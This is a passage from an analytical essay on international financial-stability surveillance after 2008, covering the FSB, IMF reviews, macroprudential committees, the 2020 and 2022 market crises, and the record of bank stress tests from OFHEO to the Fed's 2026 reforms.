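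Draghi and his staff divided the work among committees. One meets four times a year to look for vulnerabilities, with support from a group of technical analysts. If its members think a weakness needs a response, they pass it to a committee of supervisors and regulators, who may ask a body such as the Basel Committee to write new rules. A third committee checks whether countries have adopted the rules. The full membership makes the final decisions by consensus, as in the FSF.

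The third committee also oversees peer reviews among members. Each country should be reviewed about every five years. A small team, drawn mostly from other members' agencies, sends the country a questionnaire and normally does not visit. The team mainly checks whether the country has followed the advice in its last FSAP, and can look at other subjects only if the country agrees in advance. It reports its findings without giving grades. No single country can block a report that a clear majority supports, which is an improvement on the FSF's practice. Other reviews compare all the members on one subject, such as bankers' pay.

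In November 2011 the FSB published a list of 29 banks whose failure could damage the global financial system. Banks on the list must hold extra capital and write "living wills", plans that would let the authorities close or sell them in an emergency. These requirements addressed a problem that members of the FSF had discussed since 1999 but done little about. National supervisors have to enforce the requirements, because the FSB cannot.

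Also in 2011, the FSB began publishing yearly figures on non-bank finance, which includes investment funds, insurers, pension funds and other firms that channel money without being banks. These firms held 42 percent of the world's financial assets in 2008 and almost half ten years later. Investment funds alone grew from about $21 trillion to $53 trillion. The figures gave the FSB a reasonable measure of how far finance was moving away from the banks that regulators had just made safer, but such totals do not show which firms would have to sell in a panic.

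In September 2021 the FSB (2021) published a surveillance framework that separately defines vulnerabilities, shocks and resilience. A shock is what Borio called a trigger. The distinction would have helped the FSF, whose members worried about avian flu and the invasion of Iraq alongside the spread of credit risk. Flu and war are shocks, which a financial regulator cannot prevent, while hidden credit risk is a vulnerability. XBRL International's *Financial Stability Board launches surveillance framework* (2021) adds that the FSB sorts global vulnerabilities by whether they are serious now, may become serious within two or three years, or may do so later. This at least partly answers the old complaint about unranked lists of dangers.

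### Early warnings and missing data

The IMF and the FSB also run a joint Early Warning Exercise. Its organizers pick events that are unlikely but would be very disruptive, rather than trying to predict the next crisis. Twice a year, they present these events in confidence to the FSB's members and the ministers who steer the IMF. IMF staff were modest about the exercise from the start, writing in 2010 that there is "almost no limit to the range of conceivable risks".

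Confidentiality lets the staff be blunt about particular countries. It also means that outsiders can't calculate the exercise's hit rate or false-alarm rate the way researchers do for the credit gap. Blustein doubted in 2012 that the exercise would do much better than the IMF's and the FSF's earlier attempts, and outsiders don't have the evidence to tell whether he was right.

In 2009 the G20 endorsed 20 recommendations from the IMF and the FSB, known as the Data Gaps Initiative. They covered many of the figures officials had needed but lacked before the crisis, including the largest banks' exposures to one another, who holds which securities, non-bank finance and house prices. A second round followed in 2015 and a third in 2022. Governments were still filling gaps after thirteen years, even though nearly everything in finance is already recorded as a sum of money in someone's accounts. Reliance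 on AI is not recorded in this way, so measuring it is likely to take at least as long.

### The IMF examines the rich

In 2009 the IMF extended its Vulnerability Exercise to advanced economies. In September 2010 it made FSAP stability assessments compulsory, at least every five years, for 25 jurisdictions with large and closely connected financial sectors. It added four more in 2013, and by mid-2014 its staff had assessed 24 of the original 25. In 2021 it widened the list to 47, some of which it reviews only every ten years. The United States once refused a review, but no important financial centre can do so now.

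The reviews may not be frank. The economist Ross Levine studied the IMF's work from 2008 to 2012 in *Aspects of IMF Financial Sector Surveillance During the Crisis* (2014), a background paper for the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office. He credits the Fund with saying early in 2008 that big banks might be insolvent, when many governments thought they were only short of cash. But he thought the IMF had misread the causes of the crisis by blaming markets, gaps in regulation and supervisors' lack of power, and paying too little attention to supervisors who had the power and did not use it.

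Levine had good examples. American regulators knew that banks were using credit default swaps to reduce the capital they had to hold, and allowed it. The IMF blamed America's many overlapping regulators, yet Britain and Ireland each had a single regulator and also suffered severe crises. The main messages of the first American FSAP largely matched what the American government already thought, and its sharper criticism was less prominent. Levine relied mostly on published documents and gave his own opinion, not the office's. His finding is still uncomfortable because deference to American officials was one of the faults the reforms were meant to cure.

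An IMF working group reported in 2014 that country reviews often treated finance as an add-on, and that FSAPs focused heavily on microprudential questions and came too rarely to be useful for continuous surveillance. In 2019, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the Fund's financial surveillance had improved substantially since the crisis, but that its quality and influence were uneven and the budget had not kept up with the extra work.

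### New committees at home

The Bank of England had been responsible for financial stability before 2007 but had few powers to protect it. Parliament answered this with a Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which met in interim form from 2011 and gained its legal powers in 2013. The United States and the European Union also set up bodies to watch the whole system, and gave them much weaker tools:

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can order | What it can only urge |
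|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Policy Committee, Britain | Bank of England officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, outside experts and a non-voting Treasury official | Extra bank capital in a boom, and limits on mortgages relative to income or property value | Other measures, by anyone, though the main financial regulators must comply or explain |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), United States | Heads of the federal financial regulators, with the Treasury secretary in the chair | Federal Reserve supervision of a non-bank company whose distress could threaten the system | Changes to rules on banks, funds or lending, which its members control separately |
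| European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), European Union | Central bank governors and supervisors | Nothing | Action by governments and regulators, through warnings and recommendations |

The FPC used its powers early. In 2014 it told the regulators to limit loans of 4.5 times the borrower's income or more to 15 percent of a lender's new mortgages. In effect, it could now take action that the Bank's staff could only hint at in 2006.

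FSOC had more difficulty. In 2013 and 2014 it designated four companies for Federal Reserve supervision: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the finance company GE Capital. MetLife persuaded a federal judge to cancel its designation in 2016. FSOC had released the other three by October 2018, and it has not designated a non-bank company since.

The ESRB can make its warnings public or keep them confidential. The recipient of a formal recommendation must either act on it or explain why not, so it can't simply set the recommendation aside, as IMF staff did with the 2006 paper on bank losses. In 2016 the ESRB warned eight countries about their housing markets. Three years later it sent recommendations to six of them, which suggests that it is persistent and that the first warning had not been enough.

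### March 2020: the rush for cash

The FSB's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) is the main official account of the first test. As COVID-19 spread in late February 2020, investors sold shares and bought government bonds, as they usually do when they are frightened. In mid-March they began selling government bonds too, because they wanted only cash. On March 16 American shares fell 12 percent, their worst day since 1987. US Treasury bonds are supposed to be the easiest asset in the world to sell, but the quantity of ten-year Treasuries that traders could buy or sell near the going price fell to 93 percent below its February average.

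Many groups sought cash at once. Companies about to lose their revenue drew on their bank credit lines and pulled money out of money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which companies treat much like bank accounts. Investors withdrew $125 billion, or 11 percent of assets, from American money market funds that lend to businesses, while funds that hold only government debt took in more than $800 billion. Investors also withdrew from bond funds, which then had to sell bonds. As prices moved sharply, clearing houses and lenders demanded more collateral from investors with leveraged bets. Some hedge funds unwound large positions in Treasuries, and foreign holders sold Treasuries to get dollars.

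All these sales went through dealers, mostly at large banks, whose balance sheets could not absorb them. The FSB observed that each party was managing its own risks sensibly, but the combined effect was a severe shortage of cash. This matches the example of banks all selling together, except that the sellers here were funds and companies.

Central banks ended the stress. The Federal Reserve bought roughly $1.5 trillion of Treasuries in about seven weeks and lent to money market funds and dealers. The FSB thought it highly likely that the stress would otherwise have become much worse.

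Officials had seen much of this vulnerability. In 2017 the FSB published recommendations about funds that promise daily withdrawals but own assets that are hard to sell. The Bank of England had written about leverage and funds several times since 2015, and in October 2019 the IMF devoted an issue of its *Global Financial Stability Report* to the risks of long-lasting low interest rates. Most of these references come from the footnotes of the FSB's review, which was likely to cite warnings that came true. The warnings are still more specific than anything the FSF published before 2007. They were weakest on the Treasury market, which hardly anyone expected to fail.

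Measurement was patchy. The FSB knew how big the funds were, and Bank of England researchers had simulated in 2017 how heavy withdrawals would affect corporate bond prices. But nobody had added up the cash that companies, funds and hedge funds might all demand in the same week. After the event, the FSB was still asking for a better understanding of leverage outside the banks and of the links between banks and other firms.

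Governments had reformed banks thoroughly but done very little about anything else. Banks entered 2020 with much more capital than in 2007, and they absorbed losses instead of spreading them. Clearing houses, which now stand between the parties to many derivative contracts, also held up. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) acknowledged that reforms of investment funds were at an earlier stage. It also said the post-crisis rules might have made banks less able or willing to act as dealers. If so, the reforms moved some of the risk instead of removing it.

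One safeguard may even have made the run worse. After 2008, American regulators had let the funds that lend to businesses charge withdrawal fees or stop withdrawals if the assets they could sell within a week fell below 30 percent of the total. This gave investors a reason to leave before a fund reached that threshold. Funds sold to institutions lost about 30 percent of their assets at the height of the stress, against about 9 percent for funds sold to the public. The comparison does not isolate the threshold's effect, since institutions always withdraw faster. Still, American regulators removed the link between the threshold and withdrawal restrictions in 2023, and made the funds hold more assets that they can sell quickly.

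The pandemic shock reached banks and bond funds in the same fortnight, and the banks coped better, so what regulators had done beforehand did matter. Fund companies deny that they were the weak point. Eric Pan, the head of their American trade association, said that the turmoil was "first and foremost a health crisis" that hit every part of the financial system (ICI, 2020). He was right about the trigger. Financial surveillance could not have foreseen the virus, and a system able to withstand any shock would be far too expensive.

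The FSB warned in November 2020 that the structures behind the turmoil were still in place, and it set out a programme of work on them. A year later, according to Mondo Visione (2021), it had produced proposals for money market funds, but its members were still discussing funds whose assets are harder to sell than their investors assume.

### September 2022: the pension funds

The second test came from liability-driven investment (LDI), a strategy that few people outside that part of the market had heard of. Many British employers have promised their staff pensions based on salary, which the pension schemes must pay for decades. When long-term interest rates fall, the estimated cost of these promises today rises. A scheme can protect itself by holding long-term British government bonds, known as gilts, which also gain value when rates fall. Many schemes could not afford both the gilts they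 needed and the shares they hoped would close their deficits. They therefore used LDI, in which a fund borrows against the gilts it owns to buy more.

Suppose that pension schemes put £100 million into an LDI fund, which borrows another £200 million and buys £300 million of 30-year gilts yielding 3.8 percent. The fund aims to own £3 of gilts for every £1 of the schemes' money. If yields rise, the price of the gilts falls, and ordinary bond arithmetic gives these results:

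| Rise in yield | Value of gilts | Schemes' money left | Gilts per £1 of schemes' money | Gilts to sell to get back to £3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £300m | £100m | £3.00 | None |
| 1 point | £253m | £53m | £4.80 | £94m |
| 1.6 points | £229m | £29m | £7.80 | £141m |

The fund can avoid selling if the schemes send it more cash. They can usually afford to, because higher interest rates also cut the cost of their pension promises and left most schemes better off overall. But the cash had to arrive within days. Large schemes with their own LDI portfolios could generally meet that deadline. Smaller schemes shared pooled funds, and their trustees might take a week or more to agree to sell something else and move the money. If the fund sold gilts in the meantime, yields would rise again and the next row of the table would apply.

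On September 23, 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng, Britain's finance minister, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how he would pay for them. Yields on 30-year gilts rose by about 1.6 percentage points within days. Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the rise over four days was more than twice as large as any since 2000. On the evening of September 27, liability-driven investment (LDI) managers told the Bank that several pooled funds would soon owe more than they owned and would have to start winding up the next morning. Their lenders would then seize the funds' gilts and sell them. The Bank feared forced sales of at least £50 billion in a market that normally traded about £12 billion a day.

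The next day the Bank offered to buy up to £65 billion of long-term gilts. It bought £19.3 billion by October 14, when the offer ended, and had sold them all by January. The purchases gave the pension schemes time to find cash. Both this rescue and the one in March 2020 worked because a central bank can create money and buy what others are selling. No authority could create trained staff as quickly for organizations whose AI systems had failed.

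The Bank had identified the weakness four years earlier. In 2018 the FPC studied how much cash pension funds and other investors might have to find if markets moved sharply against them, and it called for closer monitoring. The Pensions Regulator, which supervises the schemes, surveyed the larger ones in 2019 about their borrowing and their ready cash. This work was more specific than the Bank's in 2006, when its staff listed general conditions such as household debt. Officials had now named the kind of investor, the kind of contract and how the trouble would begin.

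They underestimated how far yields could rise. Many funds could survive a rise of about 1 to 1.5 percentage points, which looked cautious because yields had rarely moved that far in a whole year. But that calculation ignored the possibility that the funds' own selling would push yields up further. Crockett had described this microprudential error in 2000, and a committee created to avoid it had not made anyone correct it. Pooled funds made up only about 10 to 15 percent of the LDI business, so sector averages gave little sign of the danger.

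Officials monitored the problem for four years before the crisis without acting on it. The Pensions Regulator supervised the trustees, the Financial Conduct Authority supervised the investment managers, and authorities in Ireland and Luxembourg supervised most of the funds. The FPC could have recommended larger reserves of cash and gilts, but did so only in March 2023, within six months of the crisis. It said the funds should be able to survive a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, on top of their day-to-day needs. The Irish and Luxembourg authorities set a minimum of 3 points in 2024.

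The warning had not reached the people preparing the tax cuts, either. Liz Truss, then prime minister, later wrote that nobody had mentioned LDI to her while she was working on them. Her critics reply that markets would have reacted badly to such a budget anyway, which is probably true, but the FPC's published concern was of little use if the Treasury did not raise it that week.

On September 22, the day before Kwarteng's announcement, the ESRB adopted its first general warning about the EU's financial system as a whole. But Britain had left the EU, and the warning dealt with broad risks, so it would have given a British pension trustee no guidance on what to do.

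### Do the tools work when someone uses them?

Eugenio Cerutti, Stijn Claessens and Luc Laeven compared 119 countries between 2000 and 2013 in *The Use and Effectiveness of Macroprudential Policies* (2017). Credit, especially to households, grew more slowly in countries that used more macroprudential tools. The association was weaker in rich countries with open financial systems, where borrowers can more easily borrow abroad or from lenders the rules don't cover. The comparison may understate the tools' effect because governments tend to tighten when credit is already growing fast.

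Spain provides stronger evidence, because researchers could compare banks within one country. From 2000, Spain made banks set aside money in good years to cover later losses. Jiménez, Ongena, Peydró and colleagues (2017) found that during the crisis, firms received about 9 percentage points more credit for each extra percentage point of buffer at their banks, and kept more of their workers. The rule did much less to restrain the boom, because firms turned to banks that it affected less, and Spain still had a severe banking crisis.

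Britain used its buffer in a similar way in March 2020, when the FPC cut it from 1 percent of risk-weighted assets to zero and cancelled a planned rise to 2 percent. The FPC estimated that this would let banks lend up to £190 billion more to businesses. That estimate is an upper limit, because the FSB found that banks may have been unwilling to use much of their spare capacity in such uncertain conditions. The Federal Reserve had never raised its own buffer above zero, so it had nothing to release.

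*Would Macroprudential Regulation Have Prevented the Last Crisis?* (2019), by David Aikman, Jonathan Bridges, Anil Kashyap and a colleague, finds that making 2008 much less severe would have required bigger bank buffers, longer-term bank borrowing and limits on large mortgages, all in time. It concludes that FSOC, in the US, is not designed to do this and would make little difference in a rerun. The UK's FPC would stand a better chance, provided that it saw the risks early, acted aggressively and kept its political support. Some of the four had worked at the Bank of England, which may have made them more favourable to the FPC, but the two bodies' legal powers clearly differ. In 2022, the FPC had seen the risk early but failed to act aggressively.

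### The argument over the FSB

In 2012, Blustein thought the FSB shared the FSF's crucial defect, since it could do only what its member governments wanted. He expected peer reviewers to be gentle because their own countries would be reviewed next. The FSB had also threatened sanctions against countries that would not cooperate with foreign supervisors, but after its first look at 61 countries it named only Venezuela and Libya's deposed regime. He proposed that panels of independent outsiders grade every country's financial system, as the FSF had graded offshore centers, with grades that only a large majority of members could overturn. He also wanted each country to send one full-time representative, who would attend in a crisis, but the G20 has adopted neither proposal.

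Pagliari's account offers more support for the FSB's defenders. The FSF had mostly reported on what other bodies were doing. The FSB writes standards itself where no other body is responsible, and during the crisis it produced more of them than the specialist bodies did. It pushed securities regulators to consider the stability of the system as well as investor protection. Its peer reviews also involve long exchanges between officials who have to keep dealing with one another, which may change minds that a visiting IMF team would not. Blustein himself credited the FSB with helping to get tougher bank capital rules agreed much faster than the previous set.

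The record since then supports the defenders on writing standards and Blustein on what governments do with them. Members got reform where they wanted it, as with banks, and the banks withstood March 2020. Like the FSF in April 2008, the FSB published an account of what had gone wrong only after the event, this time in money market funds and the Treasury market. Its 2025 annual report, five years after the rush for cash, listed the growth of non-bank finance among the long-standing vulnerabilities. A review of 37 jurisdictions in the same report found that many had still not acted on the FSB's 2023 recommendations about crypto-assets.

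### A narrower job in 2025 and 2026

The American government has recently wanted these bodies to do less. In April 2025 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, accused the IMF of drifting into climate and social issues and told it to return to its core work. He also said that it should be a "brutal truth teller", which is what its evaluators had wanted in 2011. But he mainly wanted it to be frank about trade imbalances and countries with big surpluses, the subject that had distracted the IMF's staff before 2008. Three months later the FSB paused new policy work on climate risk, on which its members no longer agreed.

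In the United States, Bessent chairs FSOC, which proposed new guidance on non-bank companies in March 2026. FSOC would look first at risky activities across markets and only then at single firms. Sabah's *FSOC, banka dışı şirketleri faaliyet temelli değerlendirecek* (2026) reports that FSOC would also consider economic growth and economic security, and would give a company the chance to reduce a risk before designating the company. FSOC was still working on the final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

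Starting with activities has a reasonable macroprudential case. The trouble in March 2020 and in the gilt market came from many ordinary funds doing the same thing at the same time, not from a single giant, and putting one of them under the Federal Reserve would have changed nothing. But FSOC cannot write rules for an activity and has to persuade its members to do so. Designation was the only thing it could order by itself. Weighing growth could also make FSOC slower to act in a boom, when growth looks best and any restriction seems to sacrifice the most of it.

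FSOC still receives a financial stability monitor every quarter, and in July it heard about an exercise in which American agencies rehearsed their response to a geopolitical shock. In 2006, John Gieve could not interest American officials in rehearsing a bank failure. In September, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), FSOC approved a $9.3 million budget for the coming year, and the bank regulators described their plans to simplify supervision. The overall judgment at the meeting was that the financial system remained resilient. That may well be true, but the FSF and the Bank of England used much the same word in 2006 and 2007, before the crisis.

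Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, presented the American position to the FSB in London in July 2026. She argued that strict rules that ignore differences between countries make the FSB less effective, according to TNOnline's *Integrante do Fed defende flexibilidade do FSB na modernização da regulação bancária*. She has a point, because members ignore rules that do not suit them, as the crypto-asset review found. But LDI funds escaped firm limits until 2023 partly because each authority could decide that the problem was another's responsibility. The FSB is due to consult the public later in 2026 on principles for modernizing regulation, which will then go to the G20.

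## What do stress tests show, and what do they miss?

A stress test calculates how a severe but plausible scenario would affect an institution or a system. One example is the Federal Reserve's annual test of the largest American banks, which Michelle Bowman oversees. Users of the credit gap in effect have to predict when a crisis will come, but the people who run a stress test assume it has already come and estimate the losses. They still have to choose which crisis to imagine, and several well-known tests have gone wrong in that choice.

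### How a supervisor runs one

The supervisor first writes one scenario for every bank. For 2026 the Fed imagined a recession in which unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 points to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Staff then estimate what each bank would lose and earn over the next nine quarters. In *Stress Testing Banks*, Bernanke (2013) said the Fed used more than 40 statistical models and detailed records on more than 350 million consumer loans to do this. Staff subtract the losses from each bank's capital, compare what is left with a minimum, and publish the result for each bank.

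Take an invented bank with $100 billion of assets, funded by $93.5 billion of deposits and borrowing and $6.5 billion of equity. Supervisors compare equity with risk-weighted assets. If they leave out cash and government bonds, count mortgages at half their value and count other loans in full, this bank has $65 billion of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 10 percent. The loss rates in the table are the ones American supervisors projected for the biggest banks in 2009, over two years of deep recession:

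| What the bank owns | Amount | Loss rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | $20bn | 0% | $0 |
| Home mortgages | $30bn | 8.8% | $2.64bn |
| Business loans | $20bn | 6.1% | $1.22bn |
| Commercial property loans | $20bn | 8.5% | $1.70bn |
| Credit cards | $10bn | 22.5% | $2.25bn |
| Total | $100bn | | $7.81bn |

Suppose the bank earns $3.6 billion over the two years, before subtracting these losses, and ignore taxes and dividends. Its equity falls to $2.29 billion, or 3.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. The pass mark in 2009 was 4 percent, so the bank would need about $310 million more equity.

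Under the current American rule, the Fed sets the bank's capital requirement by adding the fall in the ratio, here 6.5 points, and a year's planned dividends to a general minimum of 4.5 percent. Even without dividends, this bank would need a ratio of 11 percent. It has 10, so the Fed would restrict its dividends and bonuses until it made up the difference.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. If credit-card losses were 18 percent, the low end of the range supervisors gave the banks in 2009, the bank would finish at 4.2 percent and pass. The zero loss on government bonds in the first row matters more. The government will repay its bonds, but if interest rates rose by two points, ten-year bonds would lose roughly 15 percent of their market value. If all $20 billion were in ten-year bonds, the loss would be $3 billion, more than the bank's remaining equity.

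### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Before 2009, American supervisors had tied capital requirements to a stress test only once. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and required it to calculate whether they could survive ten years of bad credit and extreme interest rates. OFHEO needed almost a decade to write the rule. When it took effect in 2002, three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard. Both companies passed by a wide margin in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over, and the rescue eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

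Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of OFHEO's model that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. OFHEO had estimated the model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending had changed greatly. In the old data, borrowers who put down less than 10 percent were about four times as likely to default as those who put down more than 40 percent. By the end of 2008, the ratio in newer data was 16.

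Frame and colleagues fed the old model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so that any error came from the model itself. For the end of 2007, it predicted that about 0.5 percent of the loans would default within two years, but about 2 percent did. Re-estimating the model every quarter on recent loans roughly halved the errors. Adding credit scores, local unemployment and whether borrowers had documented their income reduced them further.

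The scenario was also mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would rise for ten quarters and then fall 11 percent from their peak, but they actually fell 18 percent. OFHEO would have found a capital shortage about a year before the takeover with the improved model, and by the end of 2006 if it had also used the actual fall in house prices. The criticism of the model is fairer than the criticism of the scenario, since OFHEO could have collected newer data at the time but could not have known how far prices would fall. Frame and colleagues do not think a mild scenario makes a test worthless, because holding enough capital for every conceivable crash might cost more than it is worth.

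OFHEO also assumed that the companies would take on no new business, so it tested only the loans they already had. Mortgages made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. Officials had debated the assumption in the 1990s and kept it because the alternative was to guess how much the companies would lend, and to whom. Frame and colleagues suggest that OFHEO left the model alone partly because the law required it to publish the whole model, so any important change meant a cumbersome public procedure.

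### Why banks' own tests were mild

Banks also ran their own stress tests before 2008, and most of them found little to worry about. In *Why banks failed the stress test*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gave three reasons.

Banks' stress tests before 2008 underestimated the danger for two reasons. The first was "disaster myopia", the habit of discounting dangers that have not appeared for a long time. British banks had to simulate a once-in-25-years shock. In the 25 years before 2007, the worst fall in British economic growth was 1.4 percent, but since 1857 the average once-in-25-years fall was 3.8 percent. The second reason was that a bank's safety depended on its trading partners, and on their trading partners, whose positions it could not see.

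The third reason was incentives. At a meeting a few years before the crisis, officials asked bankers why their scenarios were so modest. One banker replied that nobody had any reason to show managers a severe one, because if such a shock came, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. The other bankers looked at their shoes. This is a single remark that an official recalled after the crash, but governments did rescue the banks. Haldane also reported that some banks said a new test of an obvious scenario would take them months. He concluded that they had been using stress tests to manage their regulators rather than their risks.

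Haldane admitted that the calm decade had also influenced the authorities' tests, and the IMF's FSAP tests of Iceland had reassured people weeks before its banks collapsed. He wanted the authorities to set common scenarios, banks to publish the results, and further rounds of testing in which each bank's reaction changed the conditions for the others.

### The 2009 test of 19 banks

By February 2009 the American government had already put capital into the banks and guaranteed much of their debt, but investors still did not trust them. Supervisors tested the 19 largest, which held about two thirds of the assets in the banking system. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) reports that in the "more adverse" scenario, these banks would lose $599 billion over two years. They would lose 9.1 percent of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst two years of the 1930s.

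Nine of the banks had enough capital to get through the stress scenario. The other ten needed $185 billion more as of the end of 2008. By May, when supervisors published the results, better-than-expected earnings and the banks' own measures had cut the need to about $75 billion. Some of those measures brought in no new money. Banks sold assets, and some converted preferred shares, whose holders usually receive a fixed dividend, into common shares, which absorb losses first.

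The supervisors had to look at each bank because one bank's surplus does not protect another bank's creditors. The individual shortfalls added up to $185 billion, but the 19 banks together would have ended only about $70 billion short of the pass mark, by a rough calculation from the published totals that ignores taxes and dividends.

The test seems to have worked. Bernanke (2010), in *The supervisory capital assessment program*, reported that the 19 banks had added more than $200 billion of common equity within a year, and that nearly all those with a shortfall had raised the money from investors or by converting preferred shares. He gave much of the credit to publishing the results. Investors had feared large losses without knowing how large, and they could now check the supervisors' estimates for each type of loan.

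The public money behind the test mattered at least as much. The Treasury had promised capital to any tested bank that could not raise it privately, so a bad result would bring a bank more capital and supervisors could publish it without starting a run. Frame and colleagues call this promise critical to the test's credibility. Without it, supervisors would have had a strong reason to go easy on the weakest banks.

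The test's effect is difficult to separate from that of the Fed's emergency lending, the debt guarantees and the recovery that began later in 2009. Bernanke was also judging his own institution's work, though he conceded that bank lending, which the test was meant to help revive, was still shrinking a year later. The scenario was severe enough, since halfway through the two years the banks' loan losses had reached only about 40 percent of the projection.

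### Dexia

The European Banking Authority published a similar test of 90 banks on July 15, 2011, with a pass mark of 5 percent for the core capital ratio. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank that governments had rescued in 2008, passed easily. The Authority's *Results of the 2011 EU-wide Stress Test under the adverse scenario* list Dexia's ratio as falling from 12.1 to 10.4 percent. Only eight banks finished higher, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*.

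Dexia needed another rescue 86 days later. Belgium paid €4 billion for Dexia's Belgian arm, and the governments of Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing. The authority had asked that banks below the pass mark present plans to raise capital by October 15. Dexia was not one of them, and it collapsed before that date.

Dexia had made long-term loans, largely to local governments, and financed itself with short-term borrowing. It also owned many bonds of troubled euro-area governments. In 2011 its lenders stopped renewing their loans, and it ran out of cash. The authority's test of capital had assumed that each bank's balance sheet would stay the same for two years, so no bank in the scenario could lose its funding or be forced to sell assets cheaply.

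The scenario was also lenient on government debt. Banks had to mark down the government bonds they held for trading, but for the larger amounts they meant to keep, they only had to set aside more for possible losses, according to the regulator's text on beSpacific. No euro-area government defaulted in the scenario, although Greece, Ireland and Portugal had all needed bailouts by then. A European authority that assumed a default might have frightened investors into causing one. That was a good reason to leave it out, but investors most wanted to know how banks would fare in a default, and they could not learn that from the test.

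That October, a European Commission spokesperson defended the test, saying that the market for government debt had worsened since July and that the authority had been open about what each bank held (Agence Europe, *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia*, 2011). The point about openness is partly convincing, because analysts could use the published holdings to apply harsher losses themselves. The point about the market is weaker, since a stress test is supposed to allow for worsening conditions. A column reposted by Value Investing World (2011) called the exercise a charade and pointed out that two Irish banks had passed the previous year's test and then collapsed.

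Europe also lacked the promise of support that had made it safe to run the American test honestly. Each European government backed its own banks, and investors doubted whether several of those governments could afford to do so.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By year-end, the unrealized loss on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity was about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity. About 94 percent of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the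 bank the day after that.

Silicon Valley Bank had never taken the Fed's stress test. In 2018, Congress raised the size at which banks faced the test every year. The Fed then tested banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size only every other year and gave them time to prepare after they became large enough. The bank's first test was due in 2024.

An earlier test would probably have helped little. The Fed's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had very low interest rates, as is usual in a recession, and low rates raise bond prices. Under the accounting rules, losses on bonds the bank meant to keep would not have reduced its capital anyway. The Fed's models also did not include depositors leaving in a day.

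The Fed published its own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review first blamed the bank's directors and managers for not managing basic risks. It also criticized the Fed's supervisors for not grasping how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and for being slow to make it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The review also blamed the looser rules after 2018 and a change in supervisory policy that had made examiners less assertive. Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor but not yet vice chair for supervision, called for an independent outside review to supplement it.

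In 2022 the bank broke its own risk limits, according to its interest-rate model. Managers responded by assuming that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer, which lowered the reported risk but not the real risk. Supervisors had seen part of the danger and the bank had measured it, but neither acted in time.

### The American test in 2025 and 2026

The latest American results are reassuring, and they also depend heavily on the models and the scenario:

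| Year | Banks tested | Fall in the combined capital ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 31 | 2.8 points |
| 2025 | 22 | 1.8 points |
| 2026 | 32 | 1.6 points |

In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the banks would lose more than $708 billion in its hypothetical recession and still stay above their minimum capital. The biggest reason their capital fell less than in the previous test was that the Fed projected more interest income. S&P Global (2026) notes that interest rates did not drop as low in this scenario as in the previous one, which protected that income. RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025) reports that the Fed attributed part of the mild 2025 result to "unintended volatility" in its own models.

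Some banks did much worse than the average. Deutsche Bank's American business lost 8.2 points and First Citizens, which bought most of Silicon Valley Bank, lost 4.5, according to American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake*. No bank's capital requirement changed as a result, because the Fed had frozen stress buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models. The models also stayed largely the same in 2026 for that reason, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

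The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized new stress test rules on September 30, 2026, by a vote of six to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments each year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. From 2028 it will average the last two results for banks that took both tests. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and the more damaging one will count. The Fed expects capital requirements to move about half as much from year to year, with little change in their total.

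Banks have long complained, reasonably, that the models are a "black box". If a requirement jumps because of a quirk in the Fed's model, the bank has to raise capital or cut lending for no good reason. Averaging results over two years will dampen such errors, but it will also dampen real changes in risk. If a bank's projected fall went from 3 points to 7 because it had become riskier, its buffer would reflect only 5 points in the first year.

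Barr, who is still a governor, cast the vote against. He said the rules would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Bernanke worried in 2013 that if banks knew the Fed's models in detail, they might copy them to pass more easily and stop developing their own, leaving a "model monoculture" with the same blind spots everywhere. A duty to publish also seems to have discouraged OFHEO, which regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, from updating its model. The Fed's new procedure is more flexible than OFHEO's, since the Fed expects to revise its models regularly, but it has already run one test with largely unchanged models because it was waiting for comments.

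### The Bank of England's system-wide exercise

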